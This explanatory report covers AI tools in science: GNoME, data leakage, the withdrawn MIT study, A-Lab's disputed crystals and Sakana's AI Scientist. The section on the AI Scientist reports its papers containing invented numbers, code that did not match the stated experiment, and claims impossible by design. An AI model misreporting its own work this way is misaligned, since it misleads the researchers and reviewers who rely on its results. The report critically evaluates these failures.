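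Not every AI weather model has done this well. The European weather centre's AI model predicted tracks well in 2025, but its intensity forecasts were worse than simply using historical averages. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* that AI weather models persistently tend to underestimate storm strength. Their correction cut the European model's intensity error by a factor of three in tests on 2025 storms. DeepMind trained its model directly on storm records as well as general weather data, which probably explains part of its advantage.

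### GNoME and the 2.2 million crystals

In a crystal, atoms repeat in a regular pattern. Batteries, computer chips and solar cells depend on crystals with particular properties, so chemists want to know which new crystals are possible. In November 2023, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* that their system, GNoME, had found 2.2 million new crystal structures.

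GNoME generated candidates, mostly by swapping elements in known crystals. A neural network then estimated each candidate's energy, and the team ran a slower quantum-mechanical calculation on the most promising ones. They added the results to the training data and repeated the process. The share of the network's selections that were stable according to the slower calculation rose from less than 6% early on to more than 80% by the end.

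A crystal is "stable" in the narrow sense used here if its atoms couldn't reach a lower energy by rearranging into a mixture of other known substances. Suppose two elements, A and B, form a known compound AB with an energy of −1.00 electronvolts (eV) per atom, on a scale where the pure elements are at zero. A candidate crystal A₃B has the same atoms as a mixture of AB and leftover A. Half the atoms in that mixture belong to AB, so the mixture's energy is 0.5 × (−1.00) + 0.5 × 0 = −0.50 eV per atom. The candidate would therefore count as stable at −0.52 eV per atom but not at −0.48.

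Whether a structure counts as stable therefore depends on which materials it is compared with. The 2.2 million structures were stable compared with previously known materials, but only about 381,000 remained stable once the team also compared the new structures with each other.

The calculation also assumes a temperature of absolute zero and perfectly ordered atoms. It doesn't cover how to make the crystal, or whether something else would form first in the furnace. Some crystals that fail the test still exist. Diamond, for example, is slightly less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, but it turns into graphite extremely slowly.

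Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), two materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the results a few months later in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* They looked for compounds that were new, credible and useful, and found "scant evidence" of any that were all three. Many of the predicted compounds were minor variations on known materials. More than 18,000 contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, so they are unlikely to have practical uses.

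They also objected to the word "materials". To a materials scientist, a material is a substance that does something useful, and nobody had shown a use for any of the 384,870 compositions then in the database. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted them as writing that the compositions "cannot yet be regarded as materials". But they didn't dismiss the method. They found the compositions generally credible, and thought the work would have benefited from more knowledge of solid-state chemistry.

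Google DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by the paper's claims and that scientists elsewhere had already made hundreds of the predicted materials (736, according to the paper). Those scientists worked independently, so their crystals are outside evidence that GNoME can predict compounds that exist. They are weaker evidence that it is useful, because the scientists made them without its help.

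GNoME's survival rate is unknown. It can't be calculated as 736 out of 381,000, or 0.2%, because nobody tried to make most of the other compounds. The 736 also aren't a random sample, because chemists tend to make compounds that resemble ones they already know how to make.

Chemists have since begun to make computer-predicted crystals on purpose. Researchers described in Helix (2026), a science magazine at Northwestern University, train their models on an open database of crystals and add the ones they make, so that later predictions are based on more data. The best-known attempt is by A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that chose its targets from computed stability data, and its results are disputed too. Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, argue that AI needs to be combined with chemical insight, because materials science has too little data and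 making a predicted compound is too complicated.

Hardly anyone using AlphaFold had to ask whether the proteins in its database could exist, because they come from the genes of living things. GNoME's users have to find out whether a predicted crystal can exist, then find a recipe for it, and then find a use. The stability calculation only partly establishes whether the crystal can exist, and the energy it produces isn't a probability that somebody could make it.

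### How leakage inflates accuracy

Researchers normally measure a model's accuracy by training it on part of their data and testing it on the rest. *Leakage* occurs when information from the test, or information that wouldn't be available in real use, gets into the model and makes the measured accuracy too high.

Suppose the lung fibrosis group from earlier wants to predict from a chest scan whether a patient will respond to a drug. Half of all patients respond. The group has 1,000 scans, five from each of 200 patients. It sets aside 200 scans at random for testing and trains a model on the other 800.

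For any scan in the test set, the chance that the same patient's other four scans are all in the test set too is about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. So the model has almost certainly been trained on at least one other scan of that patient, labelled with the right answer. It can score well by recognising patients by their ribs. If it recognises 90% of the patients and guesses on the rest, its measured accuracy will be 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 95%. With new patients it can only guess, so its accuracy will be 50%.

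The remedy is to set aside 40 *patients*, with all their scans. This is easy, but someone has to notice the problem first, and nothing in the 95% result indicates it.

Leakage can also happen before any training. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, gives an example with 50 samples in two equal groups and 5,000 measurements of random noise for each sample. A researcher uses all 50 samples to pick the 100 measurements that best match the groups, and only then splits the samples into training and test sets. The estimated error rate averages 3%, although no method could have a true error rate below 50%. Some of the 5,000 measurements match the groups by luck, and the researcher picked them using the group labels of samples that later served as test data.

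In other cases, a model uses information it shouldn't have. A model that predicts high blood pressure will look excellent if the data include whether the patient takes blood-pressure drugs, but a doctor who already has that information doesn't need the prediction.

The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan collected reviews that had found such errors. In their 2023 paper, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, they counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields, and their online list later grew to 648 papers in 30 fields. The true total is probably much higher, because these counts cover only fields where somebody looked for errors. We also can't infer from them what share of all papers is affected.

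Kapoor and Narayanan also reran studies that used machine learning to predict civil wars. Several had reported that complex models did far better than logistic regression, a simple statistical method that political scientists had used for decades. Every claim they tested depended on leakage or a similar error. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models did not do meaningfully better than logistic regression.

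In all of these studies, people chose the question, built the model and interpreted the results, and they were still wrong. Keeping people in charge doesn't prevent leakage when the same people write the test. AlphaFold's developers didn't have the answers to its blind trials, which the organisers held, and nobody has the answers to a hurricane forecast until the storm arrives.

### The MIT study

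*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a late 2024 preprint by MIT economics doctoral student Aidan Toner-Rodgers, seemed to show how much a predictive tool could help scientists. It described a large American company that had given an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists, team by team in random order. The tool suggested new materials with the properties a scientist asked for, and the scientists decided which ones to test.

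The paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, with 39% more patent filings and 17% more new product prototypes. It also reported that the best scientists nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little, and attributed the gap to differences in how well they judged the tool's suggestions. This was close to ideal evidence for the view that AI should propose and people should choose. Newspapers covered the paper, other researchers cited it, and two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised it publicly.

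In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials science took doubts about the study to Acemoglu and Autor, who couldn't resolve them and alerted MIT. The university began a confidential review. That May, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. It asked for the preprint to be withdrawn and said that the author was no longer at the university. MIT didn't publish its review, citing privacy law.

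People still cite the 44% figure in arguments about AI and science, but the study behind it has no reliable data, so it is not evidence that such tools work or that they fail. The best remaining estimate of a predictive tool's effect on a field's output comes from Hill and Stein's work on AlphaFold, which counts papers rather than useful products and had no random assignment.

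## A-Lab and other self-driving laboratories

A predicted crystal is of little use until somebody makes it. In 2023, A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, tried to make dozens of predicted crystals in under three weeks. Its robots worked well, but it was hard to determine what they had made and whether anybody had made it before.

### From target to recipe

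People chose the A-Lab's targets, as *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes. They started with the Materials Project, an open database of known and computed crystals, and kept compounds that had no entry in the main database of experimental structures and that calculations predicted to be stable, or within 0.01 eV per atom of being stable. They also cross-checked the stability data against Google DeepMind's, and removed compounds with rare, toxic or radioactive elements and compositions they found in a handbook and a database of published syntheses. This left 432 candidates. Of these, 146 were expected to survive in air, and the group picked 57 whose ingredients were easy to get.

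A machine-learning model trained on 33,343 published procedures then suggests up to five recipes for each target, based on the assumption that similar compounds form from similar ingredients. For a magnesium nickel phosphate, the first recipe used the most common ingredient for each element. The second copied the recipe for a barium magnesium phosphate, with nickel oxide in place of barium carbonate. Another model proposes the temperature, in this case 900 °C.

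Robots weigh the powders, mix them, heat them in a furnace for four hours, grind up the product and measure it with X-rays. A neural network identifies the compounds in the sample from the X-ray pattern, and a separate program estimates how much of each there is. If the target makes up less than half of the product, a planning algorithm proposes another recipe.

The algorithm assumes that powders react two at a time, and it records which pairs react and at what temperature. This record helped A-Lab make the calcium iron phosphate CaFe₂P₂O₉. The first four recipes produced glass at 1,100 °C. At 800 °C they all produced the same two intermediate compounds, which left only 0.008 eV per atom of energy to drive the final reaction. The algorithm then tried combinations of ingredients it had no record of. One of them formed a different intermediate, which left 0.077 eV per atom, and at 1,000 °C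 it gave the target with a 75% yield. Such successes were a minority, since 30 of the 36 compounds that A-Lab is now credited with came from the literature-based recipes.

### How to read a diffraction pattern

A crystal contains stacks of evenly spaced layers of atoms. X-rays reflect off every layer, and the reflections reinforce each other only at certain angles:

2d sin θ = nλ

Here d is the distance between layers, θ is the angle between the beam and the layers, λ is the wavelength and n is a whole number. With X-rays of 1.54 Å, layers 4.20 Å apart give a peak where sin θ = 1.54 / 8.40, so θ is 10.6°. Chemists plot 2θ, so the peak appears at 21.1°. A powder contains grains facing in every direction, so a single scan picks up all the spacings in the crystal. The positions of the peaks give the spacings, and their heights depend on the types and positions of the atoms.

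The diffraction pattern of a mixture is the sum of its ingredients' patterns. Suppose a predicted compound should have peaks at 21°, 26°, 33° and 38°. One known compound has peaks at 21° and 33°, and another has peaks at 26° and 38°. A powder containing both known compounds will show all four peaks. The peak heights might distinguish this mixture from the predicted compound, but they also depend on the proportions of the two known compounds, and noise or badly oriented grains can hide any remaining difference.

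Chemists use *Rietveld refinement* to decide what is in a sample. They propose a list of compounds, calculate the pattern those compounds would produce, and adjust the spacings and proportions until the pattern fits the measurement as closely as possible. A good fit shows that the proposed list could be right, but it doesn't rule out other lists. For one sample from the Berkeley group, *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) found four different combinations of three compounds that fitted almost equally well, with errors between 2.20% and 2.33%.

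### The 2023 claim and the critique

The A-Lab paper came out in *Nature* in November 2023 under a slightly different title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. It reported that A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71%. To the authors' knowledge, 52 of the 58 targets had no previous synthesis reports.

Some accounts give 43 compounds instead of 41. The higher number includes two that researchers made afterwards by regrinding or reheating samples by hand.

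Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon objected on social media. According to Chemistry World (2024), Leslie Schoop of Princeton then contacted him and suggested a fuller analysis. The result was Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, which concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials at all. Seven of the 43 were only partial successes, with the target making up less than half of the sample. The critics found these problems among the other 36:

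| Problem | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The fit was too poor to support a conclusion | 18 |
| The refinement used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms were ordered as predicted, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The identification was right, but the compound was already known | 3 |

The most common problem comes from *compositional disorder*. In many crystals, two elements share the same set of positions at random. The standard calculations have to assign one element to each position, so databases of computed crystals contain only ordered versions of these compounds. An ordered version of a known disordered compound can then look like a new material.

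Mg₃NiO₄ is a clear example. In the predicted crystal, nickel appears only in every second layer of atoms, which should produce a diffraction peak at 21.1°. In the known material, a blend of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, nickel and magnesium are scattered at random. Its layers are therefore the same on average, so reflections from neighbouring layers cancel at that angle and there is no peak. A-Lab's sample had no peak at 21.1°.

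The layer spacing supports the same conclusion. The repeating unit of magnesium oxide is 4.214 Å wide and that of nickel oxide is 4.172 Å, so a three-to-one blend should measure about 0.75 × 4.214 + 0.25 × 4.172 = 4.203 Å, which matches the value measured for the sample.

Five more of the compounds were lead antimony oxides. Chemists had described disordered versions of them in 1985 and 1986.

Leeman and colleagues argue that the underlying mistake was to look only for confirmation. A-Lab's analysis tested whether the target could explain the pattern, but a claim of discovery also requires showing that known compounds can't explain it.

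The critics' own evidence has limits. They had to reconstruct the measurements from published plots, and they say that others could improve on their fits. X-rays barely distinguish tin from antimony, so for some compounds the diffraction pattern can't show whether the atoms are ordered. In those cases the critics showed that the evidence for a new material was missing. That is enough to defeat the claim, but it doesn't prove that the sample was a known material.

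Only CaFe₂P₂O₉, whose synthesis the planning algorithm had improved, had none of the four problems. But mineralogists described it in 2023 as a natural mineral, crocobelonite, in a paper that appeared after the Berkeley group had submitted its own.

### The correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the Berkeley group, replied in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the compounds. He conceded part of the criticism, writing, "We have no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement". He wrote that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, not what a person could do with its data.

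The formal correction followed in January 2026, according to Dairaghi's *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*. In the *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues report that they re-analysed the patterns by hand, upheld 36 of 40 identifications and found the other four inconclusive. They dropped a further compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the training data by mistake. They also wrote that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and removed the word from the paper's title.

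The corrected paper also counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either the ordered target or a partly disordered version. Under that definition, the critics' most common objection no longer counts against A-Lab. This is how the two sides can look at the same samples and reach such different scores:

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| A-Lab correctly identified the compounds it reported making | 36 of 40 (90%) |
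| A-Lab made its target | 36 of 57 (63%) |
| A given recipe produced its target | 30% of 353 |
| The compounds were new to science | The authors no longer claim this, and the critics found none |

The 90% figure deserves some trust, but less than a result from a blind trial would. The A-Lab team did the re-analysis itself, using the original measurements. Outside reviewers checked it, but reviewers had also checked the original paper. The two sides still disagree about some samples, because the critics thought half of the fits were too poor to support any conclusion. Measuring which elements are in each compound would help to settle the disagreement, though that is hard when a sample is a mixture.

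A table in Szymanski and colleagues' supplement lists earlier reports of the same or closely related compounds. If we count the four inconclusive compounds and the two that needed work by hand as made, the group made 38 of the 44 targets with an earlier report, but only 4 of the 13 without one. The numbers are small, and the two sets of targets may differ in other ways, but A-Lab did much better where chemists had already made something similar, as we would expect from a system that copies recipes from the literature.

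### Where the errors came from

Much of the false novelty came from the predictions. The targets came from calculations that can't represent disorder, and nobody corrected for this when choosing among them. Some targets were probably not stable either. A-Lab's attempts to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ kept producing LaMnO₃, a well-known compound that the database wrongly lists as very unstable. Szymanski and colleagues suspect errors in the calculations for three of the 17 targets that A-Lab failed to make.

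Automated reading of the patterns caused other errors. The program that did the refinements had learned the task from eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, lithium manganese oxide. Palgrave told Chemistry World that the refinements were at the level of a complete novice.

A-Lab attached a confidence to each identification. It ran 100 versions of its neural network, each with a random half of some connections switched off. If 85 of them predicted the same compound, the confidence was 85%. But all 100 versions were trained on the same set of reference patterns, so if that set didn't include the right answer, they could all give the same wrong one.

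A-Lab's researchers made the claim of novelty, since no step in the system's loop tests whether a compound is new to science. Before the robots started, they screened the targets with database filters that looked for the exact ordered structure and so missed disordered versions in the same databases. They had another chance to notice when an automated refinement fitted poorly and they suspected disorder, but they substituted a disordered version of the target and still counted a success. According to Leeman and colleagues, the disordered version was already on record in most of those cases.

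The AI was not to blame for everything that went wrong. People were also involved, but having them in the loop did not prevent the problems, because no step in the process required them to look for a more mundane explanation of the results.

The group's newer software, Dara, includes such a step. It searches combinations of known compounds, tests each promising one by refinement, and lists all that fit well. A chemist can then choose among them or order another kind of measurement.

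Fei and colleagues tested Dara on 20 mixtures whose ingredients they knew. It correctly identified all 20 from eight-minute scans, while Jade, a widely used commercial program, got 18. On 20 messier products of real reactions, Dara's best answer explained every peak in 15 cases, Jade's in 7, and a human expert's in 16. The expert had seen Dara's suggestions, so their scores aren't independent. An answer can explain every peak and still be wrong.

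Dara does not use information about how a sample was made, so it sometimes proposes sodium metal in a powder that has been sitting in open air, where sodium would quickly react. It also fails when a compound's structure isn't in its database, which is a problem for a laboratory meant to find new compounds. By July 2025 it had processed 2,453 patterns at Berkeley, including some from outside collaborators.

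Other groups are working on the same problem. *MatDiffract* (2026) tests automated identification on 875 measured diffraction patterns. *Automated multiphase identification and refinement in powder diffraction using mismatch-tolerant machine learning* (2026) describes unexplained peaks as a persistent bottleneck.

A-Lab's failed recipes may be more useful than its list of compounds, because chemists rarely publish recipes that don't work. A-Lab recorded hundreds of them, along with 88 reactions between pairs of ingredients. Lauren Walters, a materials scientist at the same laboratory, told Dairaghi that she expects data of this kind to transform the field. The hardware was also reliable. Over 18 months, A-Lab lost about 0.5% of its 2,455 samples to broken crucibles.

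### Laboratories that optimise a measured quantity

Many self-driving laboratories avoid the identification problem because they are designed to improve a measurable property rather than to make a new substance. They adjust a recipe to raise a reaction's yield, a solar cell's efficiency or a plastic part's toughness. An instrument measures the result, and another laboratory can repeat the best recipe to check the measurement.

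According to *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (2025), the most common way to choose the next experiment is *Bayesian optimisation*. The software fits a statistical model to the results so far. For any untried recipe, the model gives a predicted result μ and an uncertainty σ (a standard deviation). A formula then scores each recipe by how useful it would be to try. A popular choice is the *expected improvement*, the average amount by which the recipe would beat the best result so far, b, counting anything worse than b as zero. If the prediction follows a bell curve, this is:

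EI = (μ − b) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (μ − b) / σ

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and φ(z) is the curve's height at z.

Suppose the best yield so far is 70%. Recipe A is similar to one the laboratory has already tried, and the model predicts a yield of 72% with an uncertainty of 2 points. Recipe B is unlike those already tried, and the model predicts 66% with an uncertainty of 12 points.

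- For A, z = 1, so the expected improvement is 2 × 0.841 + 2 × 0.242 = 2.2 points.
- For B, z = −0.33, so it is −4 × 0.369 + 12 × 0.377 = 3.1 points.

The software tries B, although there is a 63% chance that B will do worse than the current best. If B fails, the model's uncertainty about that region falls and the software tries other regions. The formula balances refining a good recipe against exploring, and it depends on the model's uncertainty being roughly right. If the model had wrongly put B's uncertainty at 3 points, B's expected improvement would have been about 0.13, and the software would have tried A instead.

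### How much faster is it?

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence. Its main measure is the *acceleration factor*, the number of experiments a comparison method needs to reach a given level of performance, divided by the number the optimiser needs. Published values range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6.

To see what a factor of 6 means, suppose 1% of possible recipes are good enough. If you picked recipes at random, you would need 69 experiments for an even chance of finding a good one, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. A laboratory six times as efficient would need about 12.

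The comparison is usually with random search, though, and chemists don't choose recipes at random. Only 7 of the 33 acceleration factors in the review come from physical experiments with both methods. The rest come from replaying old data or from computer models. The factor of 100, for thin metal films, comes from a simulated campaign. Only about 40% of the 111 self-driving laboratory studies the review found reported any benchmark.

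Even a physical experiment can give a misleading acceleration factor. One laboratory made light-emitting quantum dots, tiny crystals whose efficiency can exceed 100% because one absorbed particle of light can produce two. A spread of 150 experiments reached an efficiency of 151%, and the optimiser then reached 158% in four rounds. The review lists an acceleration factor of 37.5 (150 divided by 4), but the optimiser had learned from those 150 experiments, so its four rounds didn't replace them. Those rounds also raised the efficiency by only about 5% in relative terms.

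Comparisons with people are rarer and more informative. In a study that Adesiji and colleagues describe, 50 expert chemists and an optimiser each tried to maximise the yield of the same reaction, using a large set of existing measurements. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the optimiser had overtaken them on average. Within 50 experiments it found the best conditions in the set, which none of the chemists did. Chemists start with knowledge that the optimiser lacks, but they are worse at keeping track of ten variables at once. In a much simpler task, choosing a single temperature, people needed 13 or 14 trials and the optimiser needed 10.

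The reviewers found that acceleration tends to grow with the number of variables. The optimiser's advantage over random search in quality peaks at about 10 to 20 experiments per variable, then shrinks as random search catches up.

These laboratories have a better claim to reliability than A-Lab had in 2023, but their task is narrower. Standard Bayesian optimisation needs a fixed procedure and a result that an instrument can measure. *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* notes that researchers therefore often have to simplify real experiments to fit, and it extends the method to use measurements taken partway through. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, by Lee, Yoo and colleagues, lists other weaknesses of the early systems: limited scope, incompatible equipment, and reliance on human-written rules.

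### Adding language models

An optimiser can't replace yield with a better measure or add a purification step that isn't on its list of options, but a language model might be able to. *Agentic material science* presents A-Lab alongside ChemAgents, a 2025 system in which several agents built on a language model divide up a research task. Fei and colleagues suggest a smaller job for language models: discarding compounds from Dara's list of possibilities that make no chemical sense, such as the sodium metal.

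The published acceleration factors are of little use for judging systems like ChemAgents. An acceleration factor compares two methods pursuing the same fixed goal, and an agent that can change the procedure or the question doesn't fit that comparison. An agent that interprets its own results also raises the same problem as A-Lab, because somebody has to check the interpretation as well as the measurement.

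Palgrave and Schoop could find A-Lab's errors because they knew how to read a diffraction pattern by hand. Da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, worry that young chemists who train in automated laboratories will never learn these skills and so won't know when to distrust a result.

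## Sakana's AI Scientist and automated machine-learning research

Machine-learning experiments run entirely on computers, so an agent can carry out a whole project without furnaces or robot arms. Sakana AI, a start-up in Tokyo, built the AI Scientist to do this, releasing a first version in 2024 and a second in 2025. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., *Nature*, March 2026) describes both. Unlike A-Lab, whose targets were chosen by people, the AI Scientist picks its own research question within a broad topic. It also reviews its own paper as the last step.

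### From idea to manuscript

The system works in four phases. In the first, a language model writes a growing list of research ideas, each with a title, a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. The system then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, and drops ideas that seem too similar to published work.

In the second phase, the system runs experiments. The first version of the AI Scientist needs a *template*, a working program written by a person, which it edits to run up to five experiments. The second version writes its own program and improves it through a *tree search*, in which each point is one experiment with its plan, code and results. It runs each experiment's code for up to an hour and marks the experiment as buggy if the code crashes. A model that can read images then checks the graphs and can also mark the experiment as buggy, for example if the axes make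 no sense.

Next, the system picks several experiments to build on in parallel. With a fixed probability, it takes a buggy one and tries to repair it. Otherwise, a language model chooses the most promising working experiment based on its scores, how the training went and how the graphs look, and the system writes an improved version.

The search has four stages: getting a basic version to work, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and changing parts of the method to see which matter. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the best experiment as the starting point for the next stage. In one run, the system tested whether slowing down some of a neural network's weights would stop it from relying on shortcuts. It built a set of handwritten digits whose colour was a clue to the right answer, tuned the strength of the slowdown, and added photographs of faces and birds.

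In the third phase, the system writes up its notes and graphs as a conference paper and searches for work to cite. In the fourth, a separate program called the Automated Reviewer grades the paper. A run of the system's second version takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

### The peer-review trial

With the organisers' permission, Lu and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop, I Can't Believe It's Not Better, invites work on the limits of deep learning, including negative results. It accepted 70% of submissions. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI system, but not which ones.

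One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and put it in about the top 45% of submissions. The other two fell short of the threshold. Sakana had agreed beforehand to withdraw all three whatever the outcome, and did so. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted the best one, but they never made the final decision, in which they could have overruled the reviewers. Sakana's team also reviewed the papers and thought one deserved a place at the workshop but none met the standard of the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions.

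At a 70% acceptance rate, three ordinary human-written papers would have a 97% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.3³) and a 22% chance of at most one. So one acceptance out of three doesn't show that the system writes better or worse papers than the workshop's usual authors.

The three papers were also not typical of the system's output. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) describes the human role as supplying a broad topic and picking three finished papers. According to the *Nature* paper, people selected the most promising outputs at every stage and checked that the code ran without errors and did what the idea required. Nobody edited the text or the code. Lu and colleagues point out that without this selection the system would still have written the same three papers, along with others, at a higher total cost. That is true,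 but somebody would still have had to find those three, and the one-in-three success rate applies only to papers that people had already picked.

The successful paper, "Compositional Regularization: Unexpected Obstacles in Enhancing Neural Network Generalization", reported a failed attempt to improve *compositional generalization*, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, someone who understands "jump" and "twice" also understands "jump twice". The system tried new forms of *regularization*, which are extra rules or penalties applied during training. The result suited a workshop on negative results, but it is hard to learn much from, because either a bad idea or a bad implementation by the agent could have caused the failure.

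Sakana AI's researchers reviewed the three papers and found that one credited the LSTM, a kind of neural network, to a 2016 work by Goodfellow instead of to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who introduced it in 1997. Lu and colleagues list more serious problems across the system's wider output, including underdeveloped ideas, code that doesn't implement the main idea correctly, and invented details. They also say that current AI is overconfident, which could keep people from trusting the results.

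### The Automated Reviewer

People can't referee thousands of machine-written papers, so Sakana built the Automated Reviewer. It uses a language model to generate five reviews of a paper, then combines them into a single verdict. Lu and colleagues tested it on past ICLR submissions, whose decisions are public.

The researchers compared the automated reviewer with human reviewers using *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of conference-accepted papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of conference-rejected papers that it rejects. The human figures come from an experiment at another conference, NeurIPS 2021, where about 10% of submissions went to two separate committees.

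| | Human reviewers (NeurIPS 2021) | Automated Reviewer (ICLR 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a paper the conference rejected | 17% | 52% |
| Rejects a paper the conference accepted | 52% | 17% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |

The balanced accuracies match because human and automated reviewers make opposite mistakes. Human reviewers rejected about half of the good papers but accepted few weak ones, while the program rejected few good papers but accepted about half of those that ICLR had rejected.

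Suppose an agent writes 100 papers that a conference would reject. At these rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept 52 of them and a human committee would accept 17. If the agent could revise and resubmit each rejected paper up to twice, and the verdicts were independent, the Automated Reviewer would eventually accept 89 (100 × (1 − 0.48³)) and the committee 43. Verdicts on versions of the same paper would not be fully independent, so the actual totals after resubmission would be lower.

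A more realistic batch has ten good papers among the 100. The Automated Reviewer would accept about 8 of the good papers and 47 of the weak ones, so only 15% of its accepted papers would be good. The human committee would accept about 5 good and 15 weak papers, or 24% good. Neither filters well when most of the papers are weak, but somebody would have to check 55 papers after the Automated Reviewer and only 20 after the committee.

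There are some reasons to judge the program less harshly. NeurIPS has room for only a minority of its submissions, so its committees must be strict, and the two conferences received different papers. Conference decisions are also a poor measure of quality, as the committees' disagreements show, so some of the 52 "weak" papers may have been good. A stricter cut-off would let through fewer weak papers but also reject more good ones. The program's scores put an accepted 2025 paper above a rejected one only about 65% of the time.

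Sakana AI also emphasises that the program beat human reviewers on another measure, the F1 score. This combines the share of accepted papers that were good with the share of good papers that were accepted:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The program had an F1 score of 0.67 on the 2025 papers, compared with 0.49 for human reviewers. But ICLR had accepted 44% of those papers, so a reviewer that accepted everything would have a precision of 0.44, a recall of 1, and an F1 score of 0.61, which is also higher than the human reviewers' score.

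### Do better models write better papers?

Lu and colleagues had the AI Scientist write papers with a series of language models, from GPT-4 to models released in 2025, and graded the papers with the Automated Reviewer. Papers written with newer models scored higher. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores, and the trend was very unlikely to be due to chance. Scores also rose when the system ran more experiments per paper. Sakana concluded that future versions would be substantially better.

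The program's leniency doesn't undermine this by itself, since giving every paper an extra point would leave the trend the same. But the program grades the finished paper without examining the code, so it can't easily distinguish a sounder experiment from a better description of an unsound one.

Suppose an older and a newer model each write 100 papers, ten of them sound, and the reviewer accepts 83% of the sound papers from each model. If the newer model's smoother writing raises the acceptance rate for unsound papers from 30% to 52%, total acceptances rise from about 35 to 55, though its science is no better. The reviewer's accuracy on conference submissions doesn't rule this out, because people who write carefully may also experiment carefully, while a language model can be much better at one than the other.

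Sakana's conclusion is probably right, since newer models are better at writing and debugging code, but the graph is weak evidence for it. Rerunning the code behind a sample of papers from each model would be a better test.

### What outside researchers found

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested the system's first version on a topic they knew well, reducing the energy use of recommender systems (programs that suggest films or products). They supplied a template, a standard set of film ratings and two starting ideas. The system added ten ideas and labelled all twelve as novel, although several were well known, including micro-batching (training on small pieces of data). Beel and colleagues attribute these errors to the system's novelty check, which relied on keyword searches.

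Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven produced papers, and four of those contained wrong or invented numbers. One paper still had the placeholder "Conclusions Here".

One of the starting ideas was *e-fold cross-validation*. In ordinary cross-validation, a researcher divides the data into k parts and trains a model k times, each time testing it on a different part. The e-fold version saves energy by stopping after fewer rounds. The AI Scientist planned to compare two, three, four and five rounds, but its code used two every time. The system also never reran the ordinary method for comparison, yet it reported that the e-fold version performed better, which Beel and colleagues say is impossible by design. In another paper, the system claimed to have saved energy because training time had fallen from 116 seconds to 115, even though memory use had gone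 up.

The system's built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers but missed the most serious errors. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four of the five that a conference had accepted. This early reviewer was far too harsh and the later one is too lenient, so a verdict from either means little until someone measures its error rates on similar papers.

Each paper cost about $6 in model fees and took three and a half hours of human work, mostly by an undergraduate. Beel and colleagues found this remarkable, even though they compared the results to a student's rushed assignment. Their audit covered one topic and one dataset, and the underlying model, GPT-4o, dates from May 2024.

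By February 2025, the preprint describing the AI Scientist had more than 100 citations, which reflect interest in the system rather than use of its findings.

*ScientistOne* (2026) reports a later audit of 15 papers from each of five research agents. For 12 of each agent's papers, ScientistOne's developers reran the code to check whether it produced the reported score. The scores matched in 5 of 12 papers by the second version of the AI Scientist, 9 of 12 by a system called AI-Researcher, and all 12 by ScientistOne itself. ScientistOne's perfect result deserves some caution because its developers designed the test. A mismatch doesn't always mean that an agent made up a number. Another system matched in only 5 of 12 papers because of missing files, a different version of the scoring program and random variation between runs.

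### Errors that don't appear in the paper

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, designed experiments to catch specific kinds of bad practice in two open-source systems, the second version of the AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory. They invented a task, sorting strings of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, so that neither system could have seen the answers online.

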